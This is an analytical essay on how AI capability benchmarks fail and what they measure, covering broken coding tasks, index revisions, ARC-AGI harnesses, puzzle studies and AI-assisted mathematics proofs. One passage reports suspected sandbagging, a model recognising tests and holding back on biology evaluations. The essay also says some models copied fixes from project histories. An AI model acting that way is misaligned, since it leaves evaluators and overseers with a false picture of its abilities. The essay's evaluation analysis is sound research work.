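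OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review, with five engineers on each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an earlier independent check of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written, a narrower category than broken.

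If roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% looks too high. By the lower count of broken tasks, 72.6% of the benchmark is sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks. By the higher count, it passed at least 42% of them. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others may come from copied fixes. Tests can also be too lenient and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

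Broken tasks can therefore both raise and lower scores. They matter most near the top of a benchmark, where the best models solve nearly all the sound tasks and differ mainly on the broken ones. The rise from 23% to 80% is far too large for broken tasks alone to explain, but a three-point difference between two models near 80% could easily come from them.

### When an index hid more of its questions

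Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and ranks them on a widely quoted index, released version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. Tests with hidden questions or hidden answers now carry 60% of the weight, up from 45% in the September version. The company said it increased their weight "to prevent gaming". It had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

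The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on both the old and the new version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had ranked fourth in the world with 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but it fell to 46 on the new version. Moonshot had promised to make it an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best open-weight model therefore grew from 3 points to 12.

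A natural explanation is that Kimi had done well on public questions because it had seen them, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, takes roughly that view. But most of the index had changed:

| Change | Tests | Weight in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 35% |
| Revised | AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam | 35% |
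| New | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 30% |

Kimi lost 9 points overall. If its results on the retained tests were unchanged, it must have averaged about 14 points less on the other 65% of the index. The share of the index based on hidden questions rose from 45% to 60%, an increase equal to the weight of one new test, FrontierCode 2.0, which contains 132 programming tasks. If hiding questions had revealed that the open-weight models' scores were inflated, those models should have done especially badly on FrontierCode 2.0.

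Two open-weight models, Kimi and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did fairly well on FrontierCode 2.0. IT之家 reports that Kimi scored 25.5%, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. DeepSeek scored 28%, although it is 18 points behind Gemini on the overall index. Kimi trailed most on two tests whose questions are public. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The test makes up 15% of the index, so that difference accounts for 4.4 of the 11 points between the two models overall. On the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

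Contamination could still have played a part. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so no model had trained on it, and a model that got its old score because the questions were familiar would score lower on unfamiliar ones, hidden or not. But the new tests also cover different skills, mainly scientific research in a terminal, and Kimi may be weaker at those. Artificial Analysis would have to write matched questions, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did, to tell the two explanations apart.

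The leader's steady score is also weak evidence about capability, because the two versions contain different tests. Comparisons within a version are safer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 by mid-November.

### Does hiding the questions keep a test useful?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign that it does. They studied saturation in 60 benchmarks of text-based tasks. For each one, they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided it by the uncertainty in that gap to get R, and calculated

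saturation = e^(−R²)

The result is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to separate and near 0 when they are well spread out. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the paper counts as high saturation. Benchmarks with hidden test data were no less saturated than public ones, but benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of a similar age.

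The finding on hidden data rests on only four private benchmarks. Even if hiding the questions halved the share of saturated benchmarks, from 48% to 24%, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time. The finding on experts is also uncertain, because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and Akhtar and colleagues say that age still confounds the comparison.

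A test's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the paper's combined analysis, but the effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula for saturation. The paper estimates uncertainty from the square root of the number of questions, so if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, saturation is 0.92 on a test with 400 questions and 0.64 on one with 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, which is a good reason to build them, but the size of their effect on saturation depends on the formula.

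None of this contradicts the case for hidden questions, because saturation and contamination are different problems. A saturated test no longer separates the best models, whereas contamination makes their scores unreliable. Models can saturate a hidden test by becoming good at the task, and every score on a public test can be inflated even if the test isn't saturated. Artificial Analysis has protected itself better against contamination than against saturation. Three of its tests now have between 40 and 70 tasks, so a single task on the smallest is worth 2.5 points.

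### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on expert-level questions can also rise quickly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, with 2,500 questions by specialists in subjects from mathematics to classics. The organisers tested candidate questions on the leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Frontier models scored below 10% at launch. Claude Opus 5 had reached 53% by July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

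Choosing questions based on the answers of 2024's models made the exam hard for those models in particular. Some questions got through because they needed deep expertise, and others because they hit a weakness those models shared. A later model without that weakness gains more on this exam than on one whose questions were chosen without looking at models' answers. The low initial scores therefore exaggerated how far the models were from expert knowledge, and the steep rise afterwards probably exaggerates how fast they closed the gap.

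The research organisation FutureHouse found in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the exam's chemistry and biology questions. When the official answer is wrong, a model can be marked right only by making the same mistake or by having seen the answer key.

Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in version 5 of its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 5's 53% on the original exam. If the refinement removed questions with incorrect answer keys, the same model would score higher on the new set without being more capable.

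### What a test is a test of

A test can measure the wrong thing even when its questions are clean and unseen and its marking is correct. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written driving exam has good construct validity as a test of knowledge of the rules of the road but poor validity as a test of driving ability, and fixing errors in the questions won't change that.

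Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring What Matters*, with the help of 29 experts. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure an abstract quality such as reasoning without clearly defining it. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a difference in scores was larger than chance would produce. The review shows that benchmark designers often leave out evidence of validity, but a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never demonstrated it.

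FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to test something closer to the ability people care about. Most programming benchmarks run tests on the finished code, but project maintainers also reject changes that are sprawling or don't fit the project's style. Artificial Analysis describes FrontierCode 2.0 as measuring whether a maintainer would accept the change. According to its methodology, software tests and a language model working from a list of criteria mark each change, and failing any essential check results in a score of zero. The score measures what maintainers want only if the marking agrees with real maintainers, which someone has to check separately.

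A model used to mark other models' work may score work from its own family of models too highly. For AA-Briefcase, which compares reports and other business documents, Artificial Analysis spreads the marking over three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That should reduce favouritism towards any one company, but it can't correct a bias that all three share, such as scoring polished but shallow writing too highly.

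### Scores that are too low

A weak harness can make a capable model fail. The marking program for SciCode, a test of scientific programming that stayed in the index until October 2026, used to stop after 60 seconds. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds because it had been counting correct but slow programs as failures. It had also cut models off after 100 rounds of work on an older terminal test, and after 250 on the successor. It says such limits mostly stop models stuck in a loop and make no consistent difference to the results.

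Evaluators can check a harness by reproducing someone else's published result. Before testing models on SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety reran GPT-5.4 and compared its results with OpenAI's figures (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Agreement rules out a setup much worse than the developer's, though both setups could still understate what the model can do.

The amount of computation a model uses often matters more. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the new index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. That 23-point difference is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi, so running one model at full effort and another at low effort could reverse their order.

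A model's score drops when it refuses test questions because it treats them as dangerous requests. Artificial Analysis may mark a question wrong if every available service blocks it, but considers the effect on its index too small to matter. The effect could be large on tests of biology or computer security, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in those subjects.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and that its results on high-level biology tests fell slightly. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well, which researchers call sandbagging. But of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses.

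The mixed results could come from sandbagging, ordinary differences between the tests, or OpenAI's changes to which high-risk requests the models refuse. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could disguise the questions as everyday work and see whether the scores rise. If newer models recognise tests more often and hold back, the trend in scores will understate progress, and the error will grow with each generation.

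### Checking one gain

Suppose a developer announces that its new model solves 78% of 500 public programming tasks and its old model solved 66%. An evaluator gets access to both models and works through the possible errors. The findings in this table are invented.

| Check | Finding | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be chance? | With 500 tasks, the 95% margin on the difference is about 5.5 points | 12 points |
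| Did both models use the same harness? | In the new harness, the old model solves 69% | 9 points |
| Are the tasks sound? | 50 are broken; the new model passed 20 of them and the old model 10 | 7.8 points on the other 450 |
| Did the developer choose the best of several versions? | It tested 10, and luck could have added up to 2.8 points | 5 to 7.8 points |
| Does the gain hold on new questions? | On 200 fresh, matched tasks, the models solve 78% and 73% | 5 points, with a margin of 8.4 |
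| Are the newly solved tasks harder? | All 10 extra successes are on tasks that take a person under an hour | None on the 80 longer tasks |
| Did the setup hold a model back? | With twice the time, the new model solves 8 more of the longer tasks and the old one 2 more | 8 points overall, with a margin of 8.1 |

Without the last check, the evaluator would have concluded that the new model was only more reliable on short tasks. With more time, the new model solves 52 of the 80 longer tasks and the old model solves 46, so the new model may be better at harder problems, but the sample is too small to confirm this. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task might narrow the margin of error. Otherwise, halving the margin would take about 800 fresh tasks, four times as many as the evaluator has.

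## Do the gains hold on unfamiliar problems?

Retesting a model on fresh, matched questions shows whether it memorised the old ones. But the fresh questions are of the same kind, and the model may have been trained on thousands like them. Many new applications involve problems with few or no training examples, so it matters whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem from a few clues.

### Skill bought with practice

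In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Efficiency here depends on the system's priors (what it knew beforehand), its experience (the practice it had) and the generalization difficulty (how far the test situations differ from that practice). His formula averages a quantity over many tasks that is roughly

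skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Two programs that play a new board game equally well would get the same tournament rating. But if they started with the same knowledge, and one needed 20 practice games while the other needed 20 million, Chollet's definition would count the faster learner as more intelligent. His formula for intelligence can't be used to calculate a score, because its terms depend on the lengths of the shortest computer programs for certain tasks, and no procedure can find those lengths in general. It does show that a test has to control for prior knowledge and practice.

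Such a test needs tasks that neither the system nor its developer has prepared for. It should also require only knowledge that people and machines share, or whoever has read more will have an advantage. Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), rely on ideas that small children understand, such as that objects hold together and can be counted. They involve no language or facts about the world. A nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now runs them as a series called ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence.

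### From coloured grids to games

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and must produce the output for a new input. In one task, the inputs are black grids with green lines, some of which form closed loops. In the outputs, the space inside each loop is yellow. Most people see this rule almost at once, but other tasks are harder. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) found that people solved, on average, 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the public evaluation tasks.

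ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder to find. In one task, a legend at the top links each colour to a number of holes, and the solver must count the holes in each shape below and recolour it to match. For every task, at least two people found the answer within two attempts, though the average participant solved only about 60% of the tasks they tried. On both tests, an answer counts only if every square is correct.

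*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets a picture of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out by trial which shape the controls move, where that shape should go and how the guards behave.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level of each game is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it solved half the games.

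The foundation also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that people managed every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

### How quickly the scores rose

| Test | Launch | Earlier best | Later best | Best by November 2026 |
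|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 33% (before the 2024 contest) | 87.5% (end of 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 54% (late 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026) | 100% |

The latest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds the best score on ARC-AGI-3. The older figures come from tests run under differing conditions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that entrants in the foundation's yearly contest, who work under tight limits on computation, raised the ARC-AGI-1 record only from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The 87.5% score came from a preview of OpenAI's o3 tested outside the contest. Costs also differed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task, and 54% at $30 a task for a system that repeatedly revised and checked Gemini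 3 Pro's answers.

Even so, models reached high scores on each test faster than on the one before. They took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most about 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to come close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2 also rose, from 24% to 91.25% in a year. According to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

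One explanation is that models are getting better at learning. Another is that developers and contestants are getting quicker at preparing models for whatever ARC tests next. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't prevent such preparation, because the tests control how many examples a model sees within a task but not how many similar tasks it has already seen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

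Two models in the foundation's results support that objection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72% and Inkling under 3%. A difference in harness may explain some of that gap, but Inkling's skill at new grid puzzles evidently didn't transfer much to new games.

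### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation published two results for it on the same private games. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The scores differ mainly because the harnesses differ in what they let the model remember between moves.

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI had examined this harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises old material to save space. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,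 and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Provider Adapter applies the same two features to Astra. These are some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter. It mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, though not consistently, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it wrote more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps, when private reasoning was switched off. The near-perfect score with the adapter and no reasoning suggests that preserving private reasoning can't fully explain the adapter's advantage, and that better access to the history of play contributed a good deal.

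ARC Prize treats the two figures as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. About 55 points of that 92-point gap remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from switching Astra to the adapter.

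A harness could also make a test of learning worthless by supplying part of the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule is that harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are. The rule therefore allows retained reasoning and compaction. Schema, a harness from Impossible Research, is harder to judge. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with models older than Astra, but the foundation hasn't verified that figure. Schema contains no rules for any particular game, but people designed its method of investigation, and devising such a method is a large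 part of what the test is supposed to measure.

The adapter result is the better guide to whether Astra can handle an unfamiliar game, because the adapter adds memory but no knowledge of the games. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up, which makes it harder to beat. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

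The Standard harness is fairer for ranking developers, and the choice of harness can reverse the order. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7% with their adapters.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games are small. Unlike a new office job, each game has a definite goal and is fully predictable, in that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

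### Changing a familiar problem

Another way to test for general ability is to slightly change problems that models solve well. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8k into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Someone who knows the method should find all 50 versions about equally easy. Most models did a little worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set to another, but the strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o's score went from 95.2% to 94.9%.

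Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are smaller than average. The size of the fruit doesn't affect the total, but some models subtracted five. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 percentage points on such problems, and the worst-affected model lost about 65. School exercises rarely contain a number that the student shouldn't use, so a model trained on thousands of them could easily learn to use every number in a problem. Some people would make the same mistake, and without a human score on the same problems it's hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to models.

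Later tests apply the idea to harder mathematics. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited 279 competition problems in two ways, one that leaves the original method usable and one that makes it fail. Changing a few words can be enough to make a method fail. For example, five people can be seated in a row in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but around a circular table in only 24, if only their order relative to one another matters. A solver who recognises the question and applies the old formula will get the second version wrong. On the edits that break the method, o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower than on the originals. Part of the drop may be because the edited problems are harder, but the researchers also found models applying a familiar method without checking that it still fitted.

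All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the drops can't be used to judge current frontier models. The test designs are still useful because they separate two kinds of failure. A model that fails when only the numbers change has probably memorised answers, while one that fails when the method has to change may have learned the method properly but not when to use it.

### Making one puzzle longer

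In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and made it bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure solves the puzzle at every size, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

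Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles almost every time and large ones never. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models hadn't developed a general ability to solve problems.

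Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing the model Claude Opus as his co-author. The paper argued that the models had run out of room to write every move, and that some of their answers included a note that the list was being cut short. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write a correct one for 15 discs.

The output limit explains less than claimed in the reply. If a move takes about ten tokens, solving ten discs takes roughly 10,000 tokens and 13 discs about 82,000. The models could write up to 64,000, so the largest towers were out of reach. But solutions for eight to ten discs, where Claude's success collapsed, should have fitted. The accumulation of errors over many moves explains more. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it would finish seven discs 53% of the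 time, eight discs 28% and ten discs 0.6%. One would therefore expect a sudden collapse from a model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional mistakes. Accumulated errors don't explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzle grew.

The reply's other objection, that the study marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles, was clearly correct. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. The study included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test using only solvable versions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. These are easier than their size suggests, because with a large enough boat the crossing repeats a simple pattern. On the Tower of Hanoi,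 models still faltered at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to work through the puzzle in stages.

The most useful evidence on unfamiliar problems is a comparison in the original study to which neither objection applies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the web, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. If so, the model's success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how many moves it took.

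Newer models are much more reliable over long sequences. If moving a disc is no harder than adding a number, GPT-5's error rate in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues implies that it would complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time. The collapse of 2025 was therefore not a fixed limit on this kind of model. But a longer tower has the same rules as a short one, so solving it is weak evidence that a model could work out unfamiliar rules.

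### General learning or wider practice?

*ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's January 2026 report, tied the reasoning performance of AI systems to how well their knowledge covers the subject. Claude Opus 5 became a test case that July, when it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. It was developed after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

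The researcher Guanghan Ning then ran Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. It beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with two models that it had beaten elsewhere or might have been expected to beat. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, which is hard to do without having seen similar games. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

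Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. He is right that two games can't settle the matter, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. The difference in the size of the gains is harder to dismiss, because if Opus 5 had simply become a better learner, its lead should have been similar on both sets, unless they differ in difficulty or scoring in a way that shrinks the lead.

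Models now solve some new tasks, including private puzzles that nobody could have put in their training data, and in ARC-AGI-3 they have to discover the rules as they play. How far the gains extend seems to depend on training, since they are largest on formats that developers know about and smaller on similar ones. Models may have gained both general skills and familiarity with particular formats, much as a person who has played a hundred video games learns the next one faster because they have picked up habits of exploration along with facts about video games. A model's habits will help in new applications only if they also work outside games.

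A developer could test this by making two copies of a partly trained model. One copy would practise on games with hidden rules, while the other would use the same amount of computation to practise ordinary programming. Both would then attempt three sets of new tasks: games built from the practised mechanics, games built from mechanics left out of the practice, and tasks that aren't games, such as working out how to use a simulated laboratory instrument without a manual. People would need to attempt all three sets first so that the developer could match the sets for difficulty.

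Suppose the copy that practised on games scores 80% on the first set and the other copy scores 25%, a benefit of 55 points. If they score 30% and 25% on the second set, only 5 of those points carried over, and the practice mostly taught the model particular mechanics. If they score 70% and 25%, 45 points carried over, and the model learned something about how to explore games. A similar advantage on the laboratory task would be evidence of general learning. Counting how many actions each copy needs before it improves would fit Chollet's definition more closely than comparing final scores.

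Outsiders can't run this, because it requires control of the training. They can instead prepare a new kind of test in secret and try it on models that developers finished before the format was public. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that call for new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. Those older models' scores on it will be better evidence of general learning than any later record score, as long as the harness lets the models remember what they have found out.

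## Have AI systems solved problems that people had not?

An open problem is one that no person had solved when the system attempted it, so the system can't have memorised the answer during training. AI systems have now solved many open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the best known of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

Claims that an AI system has solved a problem people had not need checking. The proof may be wrong, an older paper may already contain the answer, or a person may have supplied the decisive idea. One success is also weak evidence that a model can solve a whole class of problems unless the developer reports the failed attempts and the cost.

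### From sealed answers to open problems

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level questions whose answers mathematicians know but keep mostly private. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

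The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't account for the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model scoring 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

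People had solved every FrontierMath problem before models were tested on it. A language model first solved a fairly famous open problem in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, when OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Erdős believed that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, but OpenAI's model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible.

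An announcement like this leaves out the problems on which the model failed. Epoch AI has therefore built a test from 68 of Erdős's open problems and gives each model a fixed budget. Because the list is fixed, failures count too, and a model that solved three of the 68 would have a success rate of about 4%. AI systems have solved more of the problems when more money was spent, so a count of solutions means little unless the spending is also reported.

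### Navier–Stokes, with and without a push

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its predicted speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, offering a million dollars for each solution. Until 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

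On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had written the full proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on blow-up in fluid equations.

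Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains how Alpöge and Buckmaster's method works. They start with a flow and add small, localised, high-frequency ripples. The larger flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate it, and the mathematicians then add a still finer set. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the time of the first. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, but it required an outside force that wasn't perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth with significant input from AI, which thus helped to finish a programme that people had designed.

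OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, which its critics see as a weakness. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* describes the force as specially designed to make the equations break down, whereas many mathematicians care most about whether a fluid can blow up without one. The official description of the prize problem accepts a proof of blow-up with a smooth force, so OpenAI has a good claim to have answered the question as written, even if the version without a force is more interesting.

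There is a dispute about how independently OpenAI's agents worked. According to Globes, Buckmaster said he suspected that the company had used his information without permission, and OpenAI denied it.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up without any force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared a few days later. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a companion result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. That result has a readable proof and a Lean version, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,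 lists it as the best digested of the results announced that day.

The prize itself will take much longer because, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution announced in autumn 2026 therefore cannot win before autumn 2028.

### 722 papers in one release

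On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by a model it had not made public. Press reports differ on how many separate results the papers contain, with counts from 377 to 706. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and it has since retracted three papers because of a mistaken sign.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examines the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three retracted papers did. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary of the paper's argument. Buzzard calls even that corollary an impressive achievement and notes that OpenAI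 never claimed the code covered more.

That leaves about 250 theorems whose code may cover the main result. Buzzard has no reason to expect them to fail, but in early November many of them still needed more tests. It is therefore an overstatement to say that OpenAI solved 722 open problems, but a few retractions are no reason to dismiss the rest.

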